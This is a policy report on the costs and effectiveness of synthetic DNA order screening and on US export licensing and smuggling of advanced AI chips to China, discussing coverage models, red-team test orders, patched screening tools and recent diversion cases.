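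Companies also don't know how much screening is enough. Nearly all the providers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed called this uncertainty the biggest burden of screening. Providers can't tell whether they are spending more than their competitors, and scientists don't know which sequences a given provider will flag or what paperwork it will accept.

DNA sellers do share an interest in their industry's reputation. Industry representatives told Hovde and colleagues that even a near-miss could damage every seller if the public blamed synthetic DNA. But a careless company benefits from the industry's good name as much as a careful one does, so reputation gives each company only a weak reason to spend its own money on screening.

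### What a check costs

The best-known cost figures, $14.04 to check a customer by hand and $1.18 with AI assistance, come from an experiment. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, assembled profiles of 41 researchers and gave each an imaginary order for a sequence of concern. For each profile, a screener had to:

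- confirm that the customer worked at the stated institution;
- confirm that the institution did life science research;
- check that the email domain belonged to it;
- search sanctions lists;
- look for earlier work related to the order.

Two of the paper's co-authors did this by hand and took 15.6 minutes per customer on average. At $54 an hour, a wage the team estimated from salaries that DNA companies advertised for customer service jobs, that comes to $14.04 per customer. In the AI version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gathered the information for 10 cents. A person then spent just over a minute reading its report and deciding what to do with the order, which added $1.08 and brought the total to $1.18. The model was right about whether to flag or clear a customer 90.2 per cent of the time and the human screeners 89.0 per cent, too small a difference to matter in a sample of 41.

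A company's real costs could be higher. The estimates leave out the cost of setting up the system and any correspondence with a customer who has to send more documents. The profiles came from people with publications, patents or press coverage, but real customers include students and technicians with little trace online. The human screeners had no training for the task, so professionals might be faster. One author works for Aclid, a company that sells screening software. In a small extra test with an invented customer, eight of ten AI set-ups accepted a false institution as genuine. Acelas and colleagues want a person to keep making the final decision.

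Only flagged orders need a legitimacy check. Acelas and colleagues cite estimates that, averaged over all gene-length orders, legitimacy checks cost £0.95 and sequence screening costs £0.10, together no more than about 2 per cent of the price of a typical order. For flagged orders alone, the estimate from the same line of research is £73 per legitimacy check. RAND assumed €100 per flagged order and considered that figure cautious, since some companies reported about $20. The estimates differ partly because some include more of the follow-up work than others. According to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, companies and researchers who commented on the US guidance said the largest expense is paying experts to review false alarms. Better software could therefore save money even if customer checks stayed the same.

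It is less clear that cheaper checks would persuade more companies to screen. IFP expects AI assistance to increase adoption but doubts that every company will screen voluntarily. A team seeking money for AI screening tools on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors, did not expect companies without meaningful customer screening to adopt it even if the price fell sharply. The team mainly hoped that cheap tools would make it easier to enact a law requiring screening. Its view is more convincing, because a seller that expects no benefit from screening has little reason to pay even $1.18.

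### What the public gets for the money

The public would gain more from screening than any one seller. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening for the UK* estimates that the United Kingdom would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, a figure that IFP and Hovde and colleagues both cite. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the report in December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). A publications page at Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, credits the report's annexes to Paul-Enguerrand Fady, Cassidy Nelson, Richard Bruns and Isaac Heron. Fady and Nelson also worked on the customer-checking experiment, so the best-known cost and benefit figures come partly from the same people.

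The British analysis covered a requirement to screen synthetic DNA and RNA longer than 50 base pairs. It counted as benefits the economic damage, deaths and illness that the country would avoid through fewer pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents. IFP puts the net benefit at £150 million a year over 20 years. At £3.50 of benefit per £1 of cost, this implies costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million.

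The costs are much easier to estimate than the benefits. Synthetic DNA has never caused a disaster, so the benefit figure depends on judgements about how likely one is and how often screening would prevent it. Hovde and colleagues say that a requirement would be good value under most reasonable assumptions. RAND adapted the British model for the European Union and found a gain of €6 for every €1 spent on mandatory screening. RAND's study is a useful check on how the method works in another market, but it is not an independent confirmation, because it uses much of the same method. Sentinel Bio was also among RAND's donors for the study.

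### One order in a mixed market

If a buyer cannot tell which companies screen and picks one at random, the order passes with probability 1 − *ce*, where *c* is coverage (the share of companies that screen) and *e* is effectiveness (the probability that a screening company stops the order).

With 80 per cent coverage and 90 per cent effectiveness, the chance that a dangerous order passes is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28 per cent. If coverage is only 20 per cent, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Even flawless software would reduce that only to 80 per cent, so IFP wants more companies to screen before anyone puts much effort into better software.

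A buyer who can tell which companies screen will order from one that doesn't, and the order will pass every time. Against such a buyer, 99 per cent coverage is no better than none. If the buyer has an even chance of identifying a company that doesn't screen and otherwise picks at random, the order will pass 64 per cent of the time at 80 per cent coverage, compared with 28 per cent if the buyer always picks at random.

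According to the formula, at 90 per cent effectiveness, each ten-point increase in coverage cuts the chance of passing by nine percentage points, whether coverage rises from 10 to 20 per cent or from 70 to 80. Sentinel Bio's more detailed model produces a different result.

### The Casagrande model

In 2025 Sentinel Bio worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has spent more than 25 years on preventing biological misuse, to model how risk falls as screening spreads. They used a Markov chain, which represents a process as a series of situations with a fixed probability of moving from each one to the next. It follows one intelligent attacker who wants gene-length DNA by mail order:

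1. The attacker may give up, or the police may intervene, before any order.
2. Otherwise the attacker approaches a company. The attempt succeeds if the attacker identifies a company that doesn't screen, happens to pick one, or picks one whose screening fails.
3. If screening catches the order, the company may report the attacker to the police.
4. An attacker who is still free and still willing can try again.

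According to IFP, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing in this model. Protection improves quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60 per cent, and the reduction in risk becomes meaningful at about 70 to 80 per cent. The 80 per cent target comes from this upper range, but IFP describes it as a goal rather than a threshold, adding that 75 per cent would already be much safer than 30, and 85 safer still.

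Deterrence reduces the number of people who place an order. With 80 per cent coverage and 90 per cent effectiveness, each order has a 28 per cent chance of success. If fear of investigation made half of would-be attackers give up, the chance would be 14 per cent for each person who had considered ordering. Repeat attempts would raise a buyer's chance of success to 63 per cent within three tries if refusals had no consequences. Reporting limits this, because an attacker whom the police arrest after the first refusal cannot try again.

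The last gains in coverage matter more than the first, partly because attackers can try again and refused attempts can be reported. When few companies screen, an attacker usually succeeds before anyone makes a report, but when most do, the attacker is likely to be refused several times first, and each refusal is another chance of arrest. As an illustration, suppose half of all refusals led to an arrest and the attacker kept trying after the others. Raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent would then reduce the chance of eventual success by about 5 percentage points, while raising it from 70 to 80 per cent would reduce it by about 10.

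The IFP essay does not give the model's probabilities, which matter a great deal. The essay varies deterrence and the chance of arrest together with coverage and effectiveness, so some of the steep improvement may come from an assumption that wider screening deters more people. Readers cannot test this from the essay alone, because the full model is available only on request from Sentinel Bio. They can have some confidence in the general shape of the results, which follows from the model's steps, but less in the figure of 50 to 60 per cent.

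RAND's study of the European Union also found that benefits rise disproportionately as coverage approaches 100 per cent. It estimated average annual net benefits of €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for a condition on research grants and €4.6 billion for a legal requirement. These differences partly reflect how many sellers and customers each policy would reach. RAND allowed for repeated attempts and for attackers who order from outside the EU. It attributes the extra gain from a legal requirement to better detection and stronger deterrence. Its summary of the study adds that attackers would have fewer non-compliant suppliers to turn to.

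At most about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are known to screen. If the Casagrande model is roughly right, that is too few for large gains, though true coverage may be higher because many companies' practices are unknown. IFP concludes that slow voluntary growth will not provide much security and that governments need to require screening.

### Public lists and strategic ambiguity

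All of these gains depend on strategic ambiguity, which is one of IFP's conditions for success. IFP warns against publishing lists of companies that screen, because attackers would then know which ones to avoid.

US policy has encouraged such lists. The Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University published a leaflet for DNA buyers with a scannable code linking to a continuously updated list of companies that had attested to following the 2024 federal framework. The center's website for buyers and sellers, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, still linked to the list in mid-2026. Hovde and colleagues used the list to report that only one Chinese gene synthesis company had attested. Under the November 2026 policy, the government will publish its own list.

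A scientist who may buy only from certain companies needs a list of them, and the prospect of winning that scientist's business gives companies a reason to screen. IFP spoke to a German provider that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US federal grants. Lists can therefore increase coverage, though they can also make the remaining gaps easier to find.

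A public list of companies that screen helps attackers less when it omits more of those companies. If there are 200 companies, 120 might screen, with 80 of those on the list. An attacker with no information faces 60 per cent coverage, so if screening stops 90 per cent of the dangerous orders it checks, an order passes 46 per cent of the time. An attacker who reads the list can avoid the 80 companies on it. Only 40 of the remaining 120 screen, so coverage falls to a third and the chance of passing rises to 70 per cent. Some protection remains because the attacker can't tell which of the unlisted companies screen.

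Legally requiring every seller to screen would largely remove the conflict. Attackers would have to assume that any company in the country might screen, even if some broke the law, and a list of every legal seller would not help them. The current US approach leaves the conflict in place because it publishes the names of compliant suppliers while allowing noncompliant ones to stay in business.

Ambiguity about screening hides careless companies from attackers, but also from honest customers and outside researchers. Sentinel Bio's staff say that several unpublished tests they reviewed confirm that screening is currently inadequate, and that the tests remained private partly to preserve ambiguity. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the staff's word about the results.

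### Is one careless seller enough?

Critics of partial screening argue that if one company will sell to anyone, the checks at all the others achieve nothing. This holds for an attacker who knows which company to use.

IFP replies that the objection considers only whether a company blocks the order. Screening can also deter people from trying and help the police find those who do. IFP mainly compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police recover stolen cars in American cities in the 1980s and 1990s. Thieves could not tell which cars had one. IFP reports that car theft fell sharply in those cities although fewer than 2 per cent of cars carried one, and that the signals often led police to whole criminal operations.

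The LoJack comparison shows that hidden protection can work without being universal, but the comparison fits a determined attacker badly. Car thieves tend to steal many cars. At 2 per cent coverage, a thief who stole 50 would have a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one with a transmitter. Someone planning a biological attack may need only one successful purchase, and 2 per cent coverage would hardly affect their chances. In the Casagrande model, even 20 per cent coverage has almost no benefit. LoJack is therefore better evidence for secrecy than for low coverage.

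DNA screening differs from LoJack in other ways too. A car thief who feared arrest could stop stealing and lose only some income, but a person willing to cause a pandemic may not care much about prison. LoJack also sent its signal straight to the police, whereas they learn of a suspicious DNA order only if the company reports it. The providers RAND interviewed knew of no established way to report one beyond the IGSC. They had contacts in the United Kingdom and the United States but none for the EU, and did not know what the authorities did with their reports. The November 2026 policy makes reporting compulsory for suppliers on the government's list, which should help in the United States. Elsewhere, the monitoring that IFP's reply depends on is still largely missing.

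Imperfect coverage is more likely to stop less capable or less committed people, such as those who don't know the industry, worry about arrest or give up after a refusal. RAND similarly expects its legal requirement only to reduce casual misuse and force determined attackers to make more attempts. IFP accepts that a small risk would remain even at 90 per cent coverage, and wants further controls on live pathogens, contract laboratories and biological AI models. Joshua Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio repeated the 80 per cent target in November 2026, but said they would give screening lower priority if it one day proved less robust than they had hoped.

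## How weaknesses in DNA screening were found and repaired

A company counts towards coverage if it screens orders, however badly. Effectiveness is harder to observe because outsiders cannot tell a failed check from an order that raised no concern. Researchers have measured effectiveness by placing authorised test orders with sellers and running difficult sequences through screening software.

### Test orders

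A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the best-known test in October 2023. With the FBI's approval, the team ordered genetic material of a dangerous virus from 38 companies. Esvelt (2024), who led the team, told a US Senate committee that 36 of them shipped it. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported the result but said it was still an open question how vulnerable the industry was to misuse.

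Anyone running such a test has to decide which orders a company should refuse, and in 2023 companies had no agreed standard. A shipment may mean that the company never screened the order, that its software missed the match, or that staff saw the match and did not consider the material dangerous. Each failure needs a different repair, and a count of shipments doesn't show which one occurred. IFP describes a 2025 study that also suggested many companies shipped potentially dangerous DNA without adequate screening, but it calls the study's method "hotly debated".

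According to IFP, three unpublished studies support the general conclusion. The Sentinel Bio staff who wrote the essay worked with EBRC on one of them and reviewed evidence from the other two, which date from 2023 and 2024. Keeping the results private preserves strategic ambiguity and avoids revealing specific weaknesses.

The software did much better when tested alone. NIST built a set of test sequences from the screening recommendations of the time and sent it to tool developers without the answers. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every tool flagged more than 95 per cent of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97 per cent of all the sequences correctly. These results are consistent with the failed test orders because NIST tested the baseline performance of tools, not companies, and a company with excellent software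 can still ship a dangerous order if its staff dismiss the warning.

### A flaw that many tools shared

In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Science* that the screening software of the time could not reliably detect AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). They worked with the software's makers on patches, which greatly improved detection.

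The study is also known for how the researchers disclosed what they found. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the work began in late 2023, while the team was preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. The team borrowed a practice from computer security called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells only those who can fix it until the fix is in use. Microsoft's researchers worked confidentially for ten months with partners, including DNA companies and biosecurity organisations, and delayed publication until the patches were widely in place. According to Microsoft Research, a preprint followed in December 2024, ten months before the *Science* paper.

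Coordinated disclosure is harder for DNA screening than for most software. A typical security flaw affects one product, but *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* explains that weaknesses in screening tools tend to occur in several tools at once, because they often come from changes in biological knowledge or errors in public databases. Warning only one maker would leave the others exposed, and a leak could endanger all of them. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, who wrote the paper, belong to the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), whose members have already taken part in several coordinated responses. The SBRC has written data-sharing agreements for such cases and is setting up a permanent working group so that the next team to find a flaw will know whom to tell.

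In a July 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched tools on fragments of AI-designed variants. Two of the tools were robust on fragments as short as about 50 nucleotides, well below the 2024 federal framework's initial 200-nucleotide threshold. Of the other two, one missed too many fragments and one raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both did better.

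Laboratory work with harmless proteins suggested that current design software may not be good enough to produce proteins that both keep their function and escape the updated tools. Wittmann and colleagues still expect screening by resemblance to become less effective as design software improves. Tools that predict what a sequence does would replace it, but none is ready for everyday use. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on one such tool, nevertheless consider AI-designed variants a less pressing problem than companies that don't screen.

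### Who may read the details

Publishing the full methods would have helped other scientists reproduce and extend the *Science* study, but it could also have helped attackers. Microsoft's team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity bodies and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency, while others wanted restraint.

The team chose tiered access, sorting the data and code by hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software. IBBIS controls who receives them. A researcher who wants restricted material must give a name, an affiliation and an intended use, much as a customer ordering a sequence of concern must. An expert committee reviews the request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running permanently. The rules allow material to be declassified once the risk has fallen, and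 another organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. IBBIS also handles requests for the data from the 2026 follow-up.

Tiered access lets qualified outsiders repeat the work, which they could not do if the study were wholly unpublished. But sceptical readers must still apply to a committee before they can check the evidence. Employees of companies that make screening tools co-wrote the follow-up. Their involvement probably made repairs faster, but it also means the study is not an independent audit.

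EBRC found the same disagreement over databases of dangerous sequences. Participants in its 2024 workshops thought screening would be more consistent if all companies used the same database, but they could not agree on how to balance security against access. This was hardest for sequences that don't come from regulated pathogens, because a list of unregulated hazards could give an attacker ideas.

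### The cost of false alarms

A screening tool can mistakenly clear a dangerous sequence or flag a harmless one. With a more cautious setting, it misses fewer dangerous sequences but flags more harmless ones. Because dangerous orders are rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders, of which 100 contain a sequence of concern. If its software flags 95 per cent of those and clears 97 per cent of the rest, it will miss five sequences of concern and raise 2,997 false alarms, so about 97 per cent of its warnings will be wrong. At the 15.6 minutes per customer that Acelas and colleagues measured for a manual check, the false alarms would take about 780 hours. A less cautious setting might clear 99 per cent of the harmless orders and cut the checking time to about 260 hours. If it also lowered detection to 90 per cent, the company would miss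 ten sequences instead of five.

Wittmann and colleagues scored the tools with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines both kinds of mistake:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of sequences the tool correctly flagged and cleared, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly flagged and cleared. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that is always wrong scores −1. On 50-nucleotide fragments, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. But the score depends heavily on the mix of sequences. The study's test set had 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones, whereas nearly all real orders are harmless. The imaginary company's software, with a 95 per cent detection rate, would score only 0.17. A company therefore can't infer from a good test score how many of its daily warnings will be correct.

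A false alarm delays research, and blocks it if the customer can't produce the right documents or gives up. It also makes work for the customer's institution. According to 王, Esvelt expects the November 2026 policy to greatly increase biosafety officers' workload. IFP says a company loses legitimate customers if it screens too cautiously and risks penalties under a future mandate if it screens too permissively.

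False alarms can also weaken security. *ADAPT*, a paper on detecting AI-enabled biological threats, argues that expensive follow-up on these alarms discourages companies from adopting screening at all. A very sensitive tool that few companies use may therefore stop fewer dangerous orders than a slightly less sensitive one that most can afford.

### Defining a sequence of concern

Better software can reduce both kinds of mistake, but only if people agree on what counts as a mistake. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions that companies have had to work with. The IGSC's protocol, for example, refers to any sequence that someone could misuse to cause significant harm, and HHS's 2023 wording is also open to interpretation. Two careful companies could apply the same definition and flag different orders.

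The SBRC, founded in 2024, is trying to turn such phrases into decisions about particular sequences. Its members include DNA companies, tool developers, policymakers and scientists. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the SBRC began by running its 1.1 million test sequences through four screening tools. The test sequences cover regulated pathogens and toxins, their unregulated relatives, and organisms and genetic parts that laboratories commonly use.

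| Result from the four tools | All test sequences | Regulated pathogens and toxins only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed (flag or clear) | 80.5% | 52.8% |
| Disputed (at least one tool flagged it and at least one cleared it) | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Too little evidence (no tool flagged it and at most one cleared it) | 15.1% | 38.7% |

The tools agreed, for example, that the anthrax bacterium's gene for a protein called lethal factor is dangerous and that its ribosomal RNA genes are not. The tools could agree and still be wrong, and Alexanian and colleagues give them no special authority. The consortium used the results mainly to find disagreements it needed to resolve.

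The group settles disputed sequences through a procedure adapted from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Any member can raise a problem. If a solution gains support, someone drafts a formal proposal, citing scientific literature for every claim about risk. Members then have a week to comment and a week to vote, and anyone who votes against must give a specific technical reason. In 11 months, members made 23 proposals and withdrew only one. The accepted proposals reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3 per cent for regulated viruses and by 10.7 per cent overall, and the tool makers updated their software to match.

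This first version covers viruses that could cause a human pandemic, regulated toxins and several classes of harmless gene. Most bacteria and fungi have yet to be added, as have dangerous pathogens that no government regulates. The consortium's membership may also be a weakness, because companies that bear the cost of false alarms help decide which sequences should be flagged. The requirement to cite evidence limits that influence, but only licensed organisations can examine the test sequences. NIST, which will maintain the official US list, could check the consortium's work before relying on it.

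Specialists disagree about how wide the list should be. Godbold, Ternus and colleagues argue in *The Case for Limiting 'Sequences of Concern' to Those with Demonstrated Pathogenic Function* (2025) that a sequence from a bacterium or other non-viral organism should count as harmless if nobody knows what it does, because a gene that scientists don't understand is difficult to misuse on purpose. For viruses, they would still rely heavily on which organism the sequence came from.

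CSIS worries that existing lists are too short. The main US list has 63 agents and toxins, and export controls bring the total to about 150. An AI-designed pathogen would be on neither list, though CSIS considered designing one well beyond the AI systems of 2025. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a rule-out test, which should clear a sequence only when there is high confidence that it is safe.

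Both camps want the function of a sequence to count for more, and they differ mainly over what to do when the function is unknown. In the SBRC's first results, the tools could not classify 38.7 per cent of the sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins because there was too little evidence, so the choice would affect many orders. For bacteria, the case for the narrower list is currently stronger, because flagging a gene that nobody understands gives a reviewer little to investigate. That case will weaken if AI tools let people exploit genes whose function the published literature has not yet established.

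### Testing the sellers

Auditors can also test screening against a shared definition. EBRC reported in January 2025 that DNA companies had no way to measure how well their screening worked. NIST had developed a test set for this purpose, but companies did not have to pass it before attesting to the 2024 framework. IFP reports that later red-teaming found that some companies that claimed to screen did not screen well enough. In May 2026, Seltzer and colleagues were still calling for a certification process and a body to run it.

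The November 2026 policy assigns much of this work to NIST. IFP also wants dedicated auditing organisations, eventually with government backing. They would need legal expertise and good security to handle test orders responsibly, and enough independence that people can believe their results.

Audits examine one company at a time, so they can miss suspicious buying that is visible only when orders from several companies are compared. Seltzer and colleagues propose a network in which companies could share information about orders and customers without fear of penalties, as American aviation companies already do with safety data. The network would also show how often suspicious orders occur, which nobody knows. Companies would need safeguards for their customers' designs and protection from antitrust claims, and the network would be of little use unless most of them joined.

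Joshua Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio want 90 per cent of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-teaming by 2030. In the 2023 test, only two of 38 companies, about 5 per cent, did not ship the order. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and showing progress would require repeating the same kind of test.

A passing test result would also need to expire. The *Science* study exposed a weakness that tests with known sequences would not have found, and Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) argues that screening tools, like other software, must keep changing as threats do. EBRC therefore recommends that companies and tool developers test their systems against AI-designed sequences regularly and indefinitely. Any screening system whose targets can adapt needs the same repeated testing, with someone other than the seller checking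 the seller's claim to comply. It also needs a standing group that people can report flaws to and that has the means to repair every affected tool.

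## AI chips: export licences, smuggling and tracking

Companies that sell DNA mostly decide for themselves which orders to refuse, but the US government decides which buyers in China and many other countries can get the most powerful AI chips. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, to sell these chips there. DNA providers are trying to catch a rare dangerous order among thousands of harmless ones, whereas BIS is trying to limit the total computing power that rival countries can use for advanced AI.

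### Few makers and countable goods

Chips look like a strong chokepoint mainly because so few companies design and make them. In the figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, NVIDIA dominated design and TSMC dominated advanced manufacturing. More recent records also suggest that there are few designers, since the export licences for China that a House committee made public in November 2026 cover chips from only NVIDIA and AMD.

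A few customers also do much of the buying. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that five US companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, and that American AI companies still could not get enough chips (CNAS, 2026). New chip factories take years to build, so a buyer refused by the existing makers cannot quickly find a comparable supply. Customs officers can also count chips, and a buyer cannot copy them the way a laboratory copies DNA.

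### What a licence checks

Suppose a company that assembles servers wants to sell 2,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to a data centre operator in Malaysia. The company first checks whether export controls cover the chip. The main measure, TPP, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, well above the threshold for the controls.

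The exporter then looks at the destination and the buyer. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country need a licence wherever they operate, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). More than 20 countries are embargoed, including China. The exporter therefore has to find out who owns the Malaysian operator. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends software that searches corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. An exporter can also compare the declared use with the customer's normal business. An order for 2,000 AI chips from a clothing wholesaler, for example, would be suspicious. Declining to ask does not protect an exporter, because "knowledge" of a violation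 in US export law includes awareness that one is highly probable.

BIS staff then decide whether to grant the licence. They can see the chip model, the quantity, the buyer and the stated purpose, but not what the chips will compute. This is the main difference from DNA synthesis screening. Two thousand H100s could train a weather model, answer questions from a bank's customers or help design weapons, and the owner could switch between these uses overnight. Chip licensing is therefore almost entirely customer screening.

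A chip also remains useful for years after the check, and its owner can sell it to someone BIS has never considered. In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that many chips pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. Each resale is another opportunity for diversion, and US police have little reach because the chips are made outside the United States.

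BIS looks for diversion using trade data, intelligence, industry tips and inspections abroad. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the agency could not reliably tell where chips went after the first export. Avellar blames a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in 2027, but Avellar does not expect this to close the gap.

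### How many chips smugglers moved

Indictments and journalists' investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. CSET also cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate appears to come from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. The median is 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Because some chips are much faster than others, Epoch also converts the total to the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

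Epoch reached the figure in two ways. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts these for false allegations and for shipments that never arrived, then adds an allowance for smuggling that nobody noticed. The result depends heavily on this allowance. For example, 100,000 known smuggled chips would imply a true total of 125,000 if investigators detected 80 per cent of smuggling, and a million if they detected 10 per cent. Epoch's median estimate of the detection rate is 25 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and this method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

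The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplies an estimated number of vendors by the quantity each sells, then adds chips that probably bypass vendors, for a total of about 700,000. The published figure combines the results of both methods.

The evidence behind the first method is thin. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the documented total, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. In the larger case, the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of NVIDIA chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China.

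Earlier estimates are of a similar size, but they are only weak confirmation because Epoch took part of its market model from one of them, a CNAS study (2025). That study put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade statistics are a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' figures can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large fits the other evidence. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, also concluded from Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data that restricted chips were still reaching China.

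On Epoch's median estimate, smuggling supplied about a third of China's stock of AI computing power. That share is a better guide to how well the controls work than the smuggled chips' share of the world stock, because most of the world's chips go to buyers whom nobody is trying to stop. The smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of some 22 million H100-equivalents. Their share of shipments in 2024 and 2025 alone would be somewhat higher, because the stock includes older chips.

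NVIDIA has played down smuggling, saying that large data centres built on stolen chips make no technical or economic sense, according to Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025). Epoch's estimated total is hard to reconcile with this because it equals the computing power that xAI, a leading US developer, had at the time. But the estimate does not show how many of the chips ended up together, and scattered chips are much less useful for training a large model.

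A missed shipment undermines chip controls less than a missed order undermines DNA screening, because a single DNA order may be enough to cause harm. The developer of a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips, so each shipment that BIS stops leaves the buyer with less computing power, even if others get through.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The second large case in Epoch's list concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. The Justice and Commerce departments have confirmed the outline of an investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing possible diversion and asked NVIDIA for records in May 2025. In June 2025, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents made an on-site check in Singapore with local officials. The Justice Department then took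 charge of the criminal investigation.

Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors by November 2025, but that NVIDIA counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the other 50,000 or so could have been in storage or in transit, so the gap does not show that they went to China. Epoch's own model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none.

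House Democrats have asked the Commerce secretary whether officials halted the Megaspeed inquiry or handed it over, and whether NVIDIA contacted the investigators. The Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by NVIDIA or Commerce officials in its public statement. NVIDIA decided to stop selling to Megaspeed at least five months after the inquiry opened. A DNA provider can hold a flagged order until it is satisfied, but BIS began looking into Megaspeed after chips had already left the seller.

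### Licences for five more countries

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 moves the check earlier for some buyers by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The Commerce secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. The rule also restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and repeals a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

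Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new licence if they meet certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company that meets them can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exception spares BIS many applications from companies that US authorities can easily investigate and punish. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage, and a parent company's nationality only roughly indicates whether its staff will follow the rules. The defendants in the largest smuggling case worked for an American company, although as sellers rather than recipients.

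Under the new rule, a shipment to a company in Megaspeed's position would need advance approval. Smugglers could respond by moving to a sixth country, which is presumably why the secretary has the power to extend the list. Each country added will give BIS more applications to examine with the same limited staff.

### Legal sales to China

The government has also allowed exports of some advanced chips to China. It considers licences for NVIDIA's H200 case by case, but not for the newer Blackwell generation. BIS approved licences for 879,868 NVIDIA and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Companies had asked to export 3.4 million.

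*US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licences, so a customer can pass a check and look unacceptable a few months later.

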